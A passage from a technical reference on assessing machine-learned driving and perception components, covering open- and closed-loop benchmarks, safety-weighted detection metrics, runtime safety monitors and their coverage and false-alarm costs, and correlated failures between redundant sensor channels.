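Displacement error, the older kind of open-loop measure, does much worse. It is the average distance between the path a model plans and the path the human drove. If it predicted driving perfectly, its rank correlation with the driving score would be −1, since smaller errors would mean better driving. Wang and colleagues report −0.36 for seven models, but their table gives −0.14 (the squared rank differences add up to 64). Even that weak negative correlation depends on one model, TCP, which had both the largest error and the worst driving score. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, so models with larger errors tended to drive better. Displacement error was no help in choosing among these models, whichever value one uses.

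The 0.90 and −0.14 are hard to compare directly because only three models are in both comparisons and the second used a stricter version of the driving score. The 0.90 is also based on only eight models, and a standard approximation gives it a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues found that adding the scores for progress and staying on the road also gives 0.90, so the data cannot show which formula is best.

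A good rank on either benchmark is also not a safety claim. On Bench2Drive, a car that completes a route but hits a pedestrian keeps half its points. Of the NAVSIM subscores, progress had the highest correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, while collision avoidance had only 0.45. The collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguished the models. For a safety case, the remaining 0.5 to 2.2 points matter more than the ranking.

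### Failing a simple turn

Ranking models correctly is easier than predicting how often they will fail. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could make an ordinary right-angle turn. The test used 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct real places from recorded drives. A model failed if it left the road, caused a collision, stalled, did not take the turn or never reached the junction. Running a red light did not count as a failure.

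Four of the models also had open-loop results for turns on NAVSIM. Their plans succeeded in 86–95% of cases under a stricter rule that also counted red lights. In closed loop, the same models passed 9–68% of the turns.

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

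WA-JEPA had both the highest and lowest results in the range, so the choice of simulator mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Some of the gap also comes from differences between the tests. NAVSIM uses different turns, and in about half of them the car is already turning when the plan begins, so the model only has to continue the turn. On AlpaSim and Odyssey, the car has to drive to the junction first, and it fails the turn if it doesn't get there.

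Gao and colleagues also made a comparison without these differences. They placed garage at positions from the human drives through AlpaSim junctions and checked whether its plan for two seconds ahead stayed within a metre-wide corridor around the human's path. The plan left the corridor in 2–3% of frames, compared with 12% when garage drove through the junctions itself. The network was the same in both tests, so the extra errors came from the situations its own driving had produced.

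To find out which errors mattered, the team disturbed the car on turns that a model normally passed. Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction made Garage fail 3 of 17 turns, a model the team had trained fail 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. The difference makes sense because an uncorrected 4° error puts the car 70 cm off its path after 10 metres, while a 5 cm shift remains 5 cm.

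The direction of the rotation mattered too. The first two models failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, while WA-JEPA failed only when the car pointed towards the outside. Gao and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a single mechanism.

They also tried the reverse on 71 failed turns, correcting each plan by the car's current heading error. The corrections were typically less than 2°, and with them 36 of the turns succeeded. With corrections of the same size in a random direction, 3 succeeded. A vehicle could not use this method on the road, because it requires knowing the path a human would have taken, but the result shows how small an error could make a turn fail.

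Feedback can shrink errors as well as amplify them. On HUGSIM, the team started each turn from eight slightly different positions, headings and speeds. By 10 metres before the junction, most models had corrected the errors in heading and speed. On straight stretches of Odyssey, WA-JEPA, DrivoR and garage passed at least 87% of the time. These models could correct small errors on a straight road but often failed to inside a junction. An average over all kinds of driving would hide this problem, as HUGSIM's overall score does. Garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, although one passes 51% of the turns and the other 68%.

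An open-source lane-keeping model initially passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. Training it on recorded human driving raised the pass rate to 51%. Further training in closed loop, on situations from the model's own driving, raised it to 76% when combined with some speed rules, though the rules made no clear difference to the turns.

As a more targeted remedy, the team pushed the car off course at junctions and trained the model to return. The model then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a model trained equally long without them. But it did no better on ordinary turns in any of the three simulators, and it did worse on HUGSIM. Recovering from errors that a tester injects is therefore weak evidence that a policy will recover from its own errors.

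### Does the gap exist for detectors?

Codevilla et al., Wang et al. and Gao et al. tested policies or planners that decide where the car goes. Schreier et al. tested detectors, so their experiment is closest to a pedestrian detector's situation. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and took two versions of each, one of them from halfway through training. They ran each of the 16 detectors in the same driving software, with the same tracker and planner, on the 36 routes in CARLA. The table gives the absolute values of the correlations between the detectors' open-loop scores and the driving results.

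| Open-loop score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change at the end of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes Detection Score combines average precision with the errors in each object's position, size, heading and speed. The last two rows are "planner-centric" scores, which measure how far apart the planner's paths are when it is given the true objects and when it is given the detected ones. These scores predicted collisions worst, even though they might seem closest to what matters. One possible reason is that they ignore whether a change in the path is dangerous, so stopping a metre early counts the same as stopping a metre late.

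Ordinary detection scores therefore predicted driving much better than steering error did in 2018. This supports the use of component tests, but the result has limits. The team calculated the detection scores from logs of the same drives that produced the collisions, so the logs contained the situations each detector's errors had led to, which a fixed set of recordings would not. Including half-trained detectors probably widened the range of quality and strengthened the correlation. All 16 detectors also worked with the same planner, which received lane positions and traffic light states directly from the simulator.

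A correlation across detectors also doesn't give the failure rate of any one of them. If every detector caused ten times as many collisions in a faster vehicle, the correlation would be the same.

### Weighting errors by what they could cause

If average scores fail because errors differ in importance, one remedy is to weight the errors, most simply by distance. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with the number of collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. Its correlation with the overall driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of their routes. The correlation with collisions is more relevant to a safety case.

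Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) take more of the driving situation into account in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*. They predict how each undetected object will move during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10%. If the object would come within a minimum safe distance, they estimate the speed and type of collision and multiply the score by a factor that depends on the likely harm. The factor is 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.5 for a risk of serious injury and 0 for a high probability of death. These factors are judgements, but a reviewer can see them and disagree.

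Gamerdinger and colleagues apply the same idea to lanes and account for how errors cluster. Their score ignores a sideways error unless it continues for at least the distance the car covers during its processing delay, which is about 7 metres for a car at 50 km/h with a half-second delay. If the error is large enough to take the car out of its lane, the score also depends on what is beside the lane, so drifting towards a pavement counts for more than drifting towards slow traffic going the same way. The final score is the lower of the scores for sideways accuracy and detection range, so a good result on one cannot hide a bad result on the other.

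Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, score where the detector draws its boxes by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of the object, as seen from the car, that the box covers. The second compares the true distance of the object's nearest point and visible corners with the distance of the same points on the box, and drops below 1 only if the box is too far away. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, and the box covers 90% of it but puts it at 22 metres, the score is 0.9 × 20/22, or 0.82. A box at 18 metres that covers the whole truck scores 1. The measure applies only to detected objects, so they average it with the nuScenes Detection Score to account for missed objects and false detections.

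In their earlier closed-loop simulations, the combined score correlated at 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.81 for the nuScenes score and 0.70 for mean average precision. The weighting can also change a purchasing decision. Liao and colleagues examined a system that adds roadside sensor data to the vehicle's own lidar. When they counted only objects relevant to the vehicle, the roadside sensors raised precision from 57.0 to 67.5. When they also penalised boxes placed too far from the vehicle, the advantage shrank to 55.8 against 55.1. The extra sensors reduced false detections, but the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away.

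Developers can also train with such weights. Liao and colleagues added a similar measure to the training of SparseDrive, which detects objects and plans a path in one network. The share of plans that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, a reduction of 30%, while the ordinary detection score fell by one point. But they checked the plans against recorded traffic, so this was an open-loop result. It remains to be tested whether the car would crash less often when driving itself.

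A weighted score can also assign the wrong weights. Tanaka and colleagues designed one that heavily penalises boxes placed too far away. This score fell from 100 to 24.7 when they shifted nearby objects by 0.6 metres and to 25.0 when they shifted distant ones. But the nearby shift lowered the driving score by 0.070, and the distant shift lowered it by only 0.003. Developers using this score would put as much effort into fixing the distant errors, which have almost no consequences, as the dangerous nearby ones.

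Weighting closes part of the gap, mainly by separating dangerous errors from harmless ones. It does not supply the inputs that a car's own driving would have produced, and most of these scores leave out the planner. *EPSM* (2025), an attempt to score objects and lanes together, warns that such an offline measure cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

### How much a closed-loop result is worth

Closed-loop tests are limited by how realistically the simulator reproduces sensing and traffic. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* concludes that real-world tests of perception remain essential, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. AlpaSim replays recorded vehicles that do not respond to the car under test, so cautious models often get hit from behind.

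Results may also depend on which simulator the developers used. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, five models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. Those models passed 64% of the turns on their home simulators and 36% on others. A supplier that reports results from only one simulator, particularly its own, may overstate the component's performance.

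The parts around the component also affect the result. On Odyssey, Gao and colleagues replaced the controller that turns plans into steering with one similar to AlpaSim's. Their own model then passed about half as many turns, with no change to its network. A closed-loop result therefore applies to a particular combination of component, planner, controller and vehicle. It already includes any help from the tracker and planner, so crediting them separately would count that help twice.

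Small samples limit claims about rare failures. The 99 HUGSIM turns come from only 22 places, and differences between models were clear in just 4 of 21 pairs. Even if a model passed all 269 turns in the benchmark, and each turn were an independent test, its true failure rate could still be as high as one turn in 90 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a car that makes 20 turns a day would fail one every four or five days.

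The most useful test of the pedestrian detector would combine parts of these experiments. A manufacturer could keep its own tracker, planner and brakes fixed, as Schreier and colleagues did, and add misses and position errors timed like those in the detector's recorded output. It could then increase the length of a run of misses, the delay or the position error until the vehicle hits someone. The shuttle and the car would reach that point at different values, and each manufacturer could turn its own values into a requirement for the supplier. Each manufacturer would still have to run the real detector in closed loop, because injected errors do not change when the vehicle brakes and the camera's view moves.

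## Measuring what a runtime monitor adds

When a vehicle has a runtime monitor, engineers usually estimate its accident rate with a simple formula:

accident rate = *F* × (1 − *C*)

Here *F* is the component's rate of hazardous failures without the monitor, and *C* is the monitor's coverage. In the earlier double-counting example, one failure in 1,000 hours and 99% coverage gave one accident in 100,000 hours.

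The formula lets engineers do much less testing. They would have to drive a vehicle for about 300,000 hours without an accident to show directly, with 95% confidence, that it has at most one in 100,000 hours. They need only about 3,000 failure-free hours to show that the component fails at most once in 1,000 hours. The monitor has to stop about 300 failures in a row to show 99% coverage, and engineers can produce those failures in a simulator.

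If the developers retrain the component, they should measure *C* again as well as *F*, because coverage depends on which failures the component produces.

### Coverage depends on the failures

A monitor stops some kinds of failure more often than others. If *pᵢ* is the share of the component's hazardous failures that are of kind *i*, and *cᵢ* is the probability that the monitor stops a failure of that kind, then

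*C* = Σ *pᵢcᵢ*

The values of *cᵢ* depend mostly on the monitor and the brakes, while those of *pᵢ* depend on the component and on where the vehicle drives. The problem is older than learned driving. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) discusses how to assess systems in which a "primary" part does the work and a "secondary" part detects its errors.

Suppose a monitor stops 90% of failures to brake for a stopped car, but only 20% of failures to brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. The table compares an original driving policy with two possible retrained versions over the same distance. All the figures are invented.

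| | Stopped-car failures | Pedestrian failures | Coverage | Accidents that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| Retrained, version A | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| Retrained, version B | 20 | 30 | 48% | 26 |

Both retrained versions fail less often than the original, and both reduce the monitor's coverage. Version A still makes the vehicle safer because it removes failures without adding any, but version B makes it less safe because it produces more of the failures that the monitor rarely stops. An engineer who still assumed the original coverage of 76% would predict about 10 accidents for version A and 12 for version B.

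### A better controller in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a single neural network that did everything from perception to controlling the car, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout and contained no machine learning. It compared two successive lidar scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an object ahead, and braked if the gap was too short.

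Each of the five controllers drove 2,400 scenarios, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination.

The team then repeated every run with the monitor, replaying the controller's recorded actions. They let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If it had been allowed to brake earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard, and the team would not have learned whether the monitor could handle that hazard.

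These are the results with twice as many vehicles and the original number of pedestrians:

| Training stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, controller alone | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Monitor coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km, with monitor | 0.278 | 0.1725 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's crash rate without the monitor fell by 26%, but its crash rate with the monitor rose by 18%. Over 100 km, the stage 2 controller would have caused 69 crashes, of which about 17 got past the monitor. The stage 5 controller would have caused 51, of which about 20 got past. Further training removed many crashes that the monitor could prevent but added some that it couldn't, so the stage 5 controller resembles version B in the invented example.

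At all four traffic levels, the stage 5 controller was the safest by itself, but the car was safest with the stage 2 controller. A developer who chose a controller by testing each one alone would have chosen the wrong one every time. The car crashed 4% more often with the stage 5 controller than with the stage 2 controller in the lightest traffic, and up to 18% more often in heavier traffic. Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, and with at most 600 crashes per controller at each level, the 4% increase could easily be due to chance. The fall in coverage from 75% to 60% is too large to be due to chance.

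Averaged over the four levels, the car crashed 0.154 times per km with the stage 2 controller and 0.174 times with stage 5. Someone who measured the stage 5 controller alone and assumed coverage had stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The simulated car was very immature. Even at its best, with the monitor and in the lightest traffic, it crashed about once every 8 km. Terrosi and colleagues stress that the numbers do not carry over to real vehicles. They offer the result as proof that such "nasty surprises" can happen, and do not claim to know how common they are. The study covers only one training run and one monitor, and nobody seems to have published a replication with a better-trained controller. The car was safer at stage 5 than at stage 1 in all traffic conditions, so more training was not harmful overall.

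A reviewer therefore can't use the 39% as a correction factor. But a safety case that takes its coverage figure from an earlier version of the component has a gap, and the developers should have to fill it with tests. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the component and monitor together after every change to the component, which is much more work than assessing them separately. The University of York's process for updating learned components goes further in one respect, since developers create new monitors whenever they retrain the model (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*).

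### Monitors that do not depend on the kind of mistake

Runtime assurance, described earlier for aircraft, avoids much of this problem. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a similar design for a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. A conventional controller takes over if the next command would put the system in a state from which the conventional controller could not recover. The switch doesn't depend on why the command was wrong, so retraining should not create a kind of mistake that the monitor misses. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately under-trained the learned controller and then retrained it during operation. In the last 1,000 runs, the conventional controller took over only once.

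This protection requires an accurate model of the machine. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tested a "shield", a filter that blocks commands it calculates to be unsafe, on a simulated vehicle whose mass and braking force changed. When the shield kept its old settings, collisions occurred, mainly when the vehicle was heavy or its brakes were weak. New settings eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A change in the vehicle can therefore change the monitor's coverage even if the component and monitor stay the same.

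In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider another solution, a second channel so simple and thoroughly analysed that engineers can plausibly claim it is perfect. A perfect monitor would have full coverage whatever mistakes the component made. The lidar monitor in the driving experiment could not support that claim, because it let through at least 24% of crashes at every stage. Perfection is hard to argue for on a busy street, where a monitor also has to predict what people will do.

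### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Coverage has another weakness as a measure. A monitor that never lets the car leave the garage has a coverage of 100%. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that include this cost. They give each situation a safety score *S* and a mission score *M*, which reflects how well the vehicle does its job, and average the differences over all situations in the operating domain:

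- safety gain = average of (*S* with the monitor − *S* without it)
- residual hazard = average of (*S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor)
- availability cost = average of (*M* without the monitor − *M* with it)

The safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the component would cause without the monitor. If every accident counts equally, coverage is the safety gain divided by that sum.

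The monitor at the beginning of this reference raised the alarm for 90 of a detector's 100 dangerous failures, but 20 of those alarms came too late. Suppose the failures occurred over 1,000 approaches to a crossing, and the monitor also stopped the car unnecessarily in 180 of the other 900. For each approach, *S* is 0 if there is a collision and 1 otherwise, and *M* is 0 if there is an unnecessary stop and 1 otherwise.

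| What the tester counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms only | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Collisions, with late alarms as failures | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.180 |
| Collisions, if 5 unnecessary stops also cause one | 0.065 | 0.035 | 0.180 |

The detector and the monitor are the same in all three rows. The residual hazard more than triples because the tester examines later steps between the alarm and the accident.

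Guerin and colleagues found an even larger difference in a simulated test of emergency braking. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the team disturbed the camera image in 12 ways, such as adding smoke or sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if the detector's boxes changed implausibly between frames. When the team scored each frame by whether the monitor flagged the detector's errors, the safety gain was 0.187, the residual hazard 0.060 and the availability cost 0.065. When they counted accidents and the time the car spent moving, the safety gain was 0.075, the residual hazard 0.075 and the availability cost 0.800.

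Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and raised false alarms in one frame out of 15, which seems tolerable. In simulation, it prevented half of the accidents, or about 4 out of 8 in 53 runs, but cut the car's driving time by 80%, because the car stopped at the first false alarm, which ended the run.

Guerin and colleagues also warn that the results apply only to one model in one operating domain, which is consistent with the driving experiment. If a supplier quotes a monitor's safety gain, a buyer should ask which detector the monitor was tested with and whether the tester counted frames or accidents.

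### Watching the conditions, the input and the model

A runtime monitor can check whether the vehicle is inside its operating domain, whether the input resembles the training data, or whether the model is behaving oddly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one monitor of each kind on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

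The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the permitted approach path. The input monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edge content and entropy (roughly, how varied its grey levels are), and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training data. The third monitor compared the values in the network's last layer before its output with the values that layer produced for correct detections in training.

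The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. Dario and colleagues counted the network as wrong if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately, or reported one that wasn't there. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
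|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors halve the residual hazard. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, but the gain of 0.097 is slightly less than the 0.102 expected if each monitor caught errors independently of the others.

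The last two columns are more discouraging. The operating-domain and input monitors reject wrong results at only a slightly higher rate than correct ones, so they do little better than rejecting images at random. The network is wrong in 20% of all images and in 18% of those that all three monitors accept, so most of the fall in residual hazard comes from using fewer images.

This is a little unfair to the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions its designers planned for. Rejecting an image from outside those conditions is correct even if the network happened to detect the runway. Still, Dario and colleagues themselves consider the availability too low for safety-critical systems.

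They also tested the input and model monitors on images with artificial fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The input monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor caught just 6% of the errors. Under medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the input monitor caught only 16% of those errors. A single coverage figure for either monitor would therefore depend on how much fog, blur and noise the tester included.

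All these tests used separate images. An aircraft on approach records many images of the same runway, so the ones the monitors accept might be enough. But the monitors might also reject many in a row just before touchdown. The published figures don't show which would happen.

The German Aerospace Center tested similar monitors in flight, on a system meant to stop an air taxi from landing on people. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, substituted a six-rotor drone for the air taxi and mannequins for people. The detector's operating domain included heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10° of vertical. The team deliberately broke these limits on several of the 12 flights, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45°.

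The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587. Over all the flights, the detector's precision was 0.74 and its recall 0.51, so it missed about half the mannequins. In images taken within the operating domain, precision was 0.96 and recall 0.87.

The benefit is much clearer here than in the runway study, probably because the drone went so far outside its limits. An operating-domain monitor is most useful when the vehicle often leaves its domain and the component then fails badly. It does not help with failures inside the domain, where the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins. Torens and colleagues do not report what share of the images the monitor would have rejected, so readers can't calculate how much it would reduce availability. Even that figure would be a poor guide to normal service, because the flights were designed to break the limits.

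On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. The highest edge value among the blurred images was 0.01, and the lowest among the flights within the operating domain was 0.1, so a simple threshold would separate the two groups. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor that checked only those three would have missed the fault.

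The monitors warned a pilot, who could also see the camera image and decide what to do, but they were not connected to the autopilot. The test therefore measured how well the detector works inside and outside its limits, but not coverage, because alarms triggered no intervention.

### False alarms

Dangerous failures are rare, so even a fairly good monitor can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, trained several monitors to predict when a detector would miss something, using the weather, type of road, time of day and image quality. They then counted only hazardous misses, meaning a missed car in the vehicle's path, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images.

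A neural network had the highest safety gain of the monitors, 0.0048, with an availability cost of 0.77. It rejected about 160 harmless results for every hazardous miss it caught. A decision tree had a lower safety gain than a monitor that raised alarms at random, with nearly the same availability cost. The test set contained only about 11 hazardous misses, so the ranking could be due to chance.

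Salvi and colleagues favour their own monitor, which rarely interrupts the drive (its availability cost was 0.03). But it caught none of the hazardous misses, so its safety gain was zero, and on this evidence it should get no mitigation credit for that hazard.

False alarms were also frequent in the driving experiment by Terrosi and colleagues. The monitor raised one in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although they probably came in bursts. The count includes any warning raised more than two seconds before a crash. The monitor could not brake in response to these false alarms, so the measured crash rates exclude any collisions that unnecessary stops would cause.

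To include those collisions, the formula needs a second term:

accident rate = *F* × (1 − *C*) + *A* × *q*

*A* is the rate of unnecessary interventions, and *q* is the probability that one of them causes an accident. The earlier figures were one hazardous failure in 1,000 hours and one collision per 100 unnecessary stops. At a less sensitive setting, the monitor covers 90% of failures and stops the car unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours. The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ accidents an hour, about a ninth of the rate without a monitor. At a more sensitive setting, the monitor covers 99% of failures but stops the car unnecessarily once in ten hours. The total rises to 1.01 × 10⁻³ accidents an hour, slightly worse than having no monitor.

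The best setting also changes as the component improves. If retraining reduces the hazardous failures to one in 100,000 hours, the component alone would cause 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, and adding the monitor at its cautious setting would raise that to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Coverage is still 90%, but the monitor now slightly increases the accident rate because there are so few accidents left for it to prevent. Terrosi and colleagues also point out that a better controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that cause the monitor to brake. Their test did not include this risk.

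### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle has time to act on it. With a half-second delay before braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, so the alarm must come at least 1.4 seconds before the car would hit a stationary object. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31 metres to stop and 2.2 seconds of warning. A monitor that raises the alarm 1.8 seconds ahead prevents the collision on the dry road, but on the wet road the car still hits the object at about 25 km/h.

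Coverage counts the wet-road case as a failure, although halving the impact speed could save a pedestrian's life. A safety case that takes severity into account could give the monitor some credit for the lower speed. Terrosi and colleagues count every crash equally and suggest severity as a topic for later work.

Many tests leave out timing. Guerin and colleagues' braking simulation assumed that the car stopped from one frame to the next, so their monitor could hardly be late. In a real car, the monitor would probably have prevented fewer than half of the accidents. The landing and driving-image studies scored each image separately and had no vehicle to stop.

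### Fallbacks that are unsafe themselves

Even a correct and timely alarm can lead to harm if the fallback is wrong for the situation. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* and found that most studies of monitors do not examine what the vehicle should do after the alarm. The usual choices are to return control to a human or to brake hard. They note that a handover can be dangerous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A simpler backup controller would often be better, but it is hard to build one that can navigate without the learned perception that has just failed.

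Whether a monitor helps at all can depend on the fallback. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones, and a monitor takes a closer look at each and rejects any that seem to contain a road or a building. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

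When the team scored the monitor on how well it rejected unsafe zones, the safety gain was 0.805 and the residual hazard 0.195. The gain fell to 0.108 and the hazard rose to 0.212 when they scored the safety of the drone's actual landing site. The difference comes from safe zones that the monitor wrongly rejected, which may leave the drone with nowhere safe to land. In some images the safety gain was negative, meaning the drone would have been safer without the monitor.

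This problem is milder for the air taxi. If its detector reports a person who isn't there, it can hover, land somewhere else or ask a pilot for help. But Torens and colleagues point out that these options can run out, and that an attacker might cause false detections at several landing sites at once. An air taxi low on battery would then have to land on a site that its detector reports as occupied.

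A vehicle can also respond in stages. In an example by Vardal and colleagues, a learned monitor estimates from the camera image how accurate a road-sign classifier is likely to be under the current haze and blur. Above 70%, the vehicle drives normally. Between 40% and 70%, it limits its top speed, which gives it more time to gather images of each sign. Below 40%, it stops or hands control to a person. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real developer would have to derive them from the vehicle's hazards. Many false alarms would then slow the vehicle instead of stopping it in traffic.

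## Checking that redundant channels fail separately

The safety credit for a second channel that can stop the vehicle by itself comes from multiplying the two channels' miss rates. If a camera channel misses one pedestrian in 100, and a lidar channel misses one in 100 for unrelated reasons, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. ISO 26262 reflects the same idea by requiring the two halves of a divided safety requirement to be independent.

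Multiplying the two channels' miss rates is valid only if either channel can trigger the brakes alone. If the planner waits for both to agree, the vehicle misses a pedestrian whenever either channel does, about once in 50 encounters. If one network fuses the camera and lidar data, there are no separate results to multiply, so engineers have to test the network as a single channel. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that a fused channel designed around three sensors may not work properly when one is missing.

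Redundant channels would need far less testing if they failed independently. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that learned perception is safer than human drivers in Germany. Their lowest estimate was 1.5 trillion images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. With two independent channels, the number of images falls to 52 million. If the pair may fail once in a million cases, each channel may fail once in a thousand, which is far easier to check.

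Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, used this argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It proposed separately engineered sensing subsystems as an alternative to more than a billion hours of test driving, and stated that some pairs of sensors have uncorrelated errors. It supported this with sensible physical reasoning rather than measurements. Bad weather affects a camera but hardly affects a radar, while stray metal objects affect a radar but not a camera. Fog affects both camera and lidar, but Mobileye expected the camera to miss an object and the lidar to report one that isn't there.

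Software engineers had already found that separate development does not guarantee separate failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without communicating. The programs failed together significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some cases are harder than others for everyone. If channel A fails on a case, the case is probably a hard one, so channel B is more likely to fail on it too.

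### Networks that share their mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same effect in small neural networks. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters (the EMNIST dataset) or objects in tiny photographs (CIFAR10), and varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the networks always fail on the same images.

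| What differed between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Only separate training data made a clear difference, and even then the correlation was close to 0.6. The result for architecture is weak evidence because the second design just added one layer to the first.

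The networks' confidence did not distinguish shared errors from other errors. In the one-eighth of images where the networks were most certain, the correlation was almost 1 even when all three factors differed. That group probably contained few errors, but a monitor relying on either network's confidence would have missed them.

The team also trained pairs to be independent by penalising a network for repeating its partner's wrong answer. A heavy penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked better, lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%.

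Adding more networks helped less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Five normally trained networks each recognised about 91% of the letters, and all five were wrong on 4% of them. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million.

To imitate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks a three-dimensional digit from 3D-MNIST, with each network seeing it from a different angle. The average correlation was only 0.24, but all five networks were wrong at once about 3% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% if their errors had been independent. These are toy problems from 2021, and the team warns that the numbers do not apply directly to cameras, lidars and radars.

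### What correlation costs

For two channels that each miss a share *p* of cases, with correlation *ρ* between their misses,

*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each channel misses 1% of pedestrians, the second channel is worth this much:

| Correlation | Both miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
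| 0.25 | 0.26% | 4 times |
| 0.4 | 0.41% | 2.5 times |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 1.7 times |

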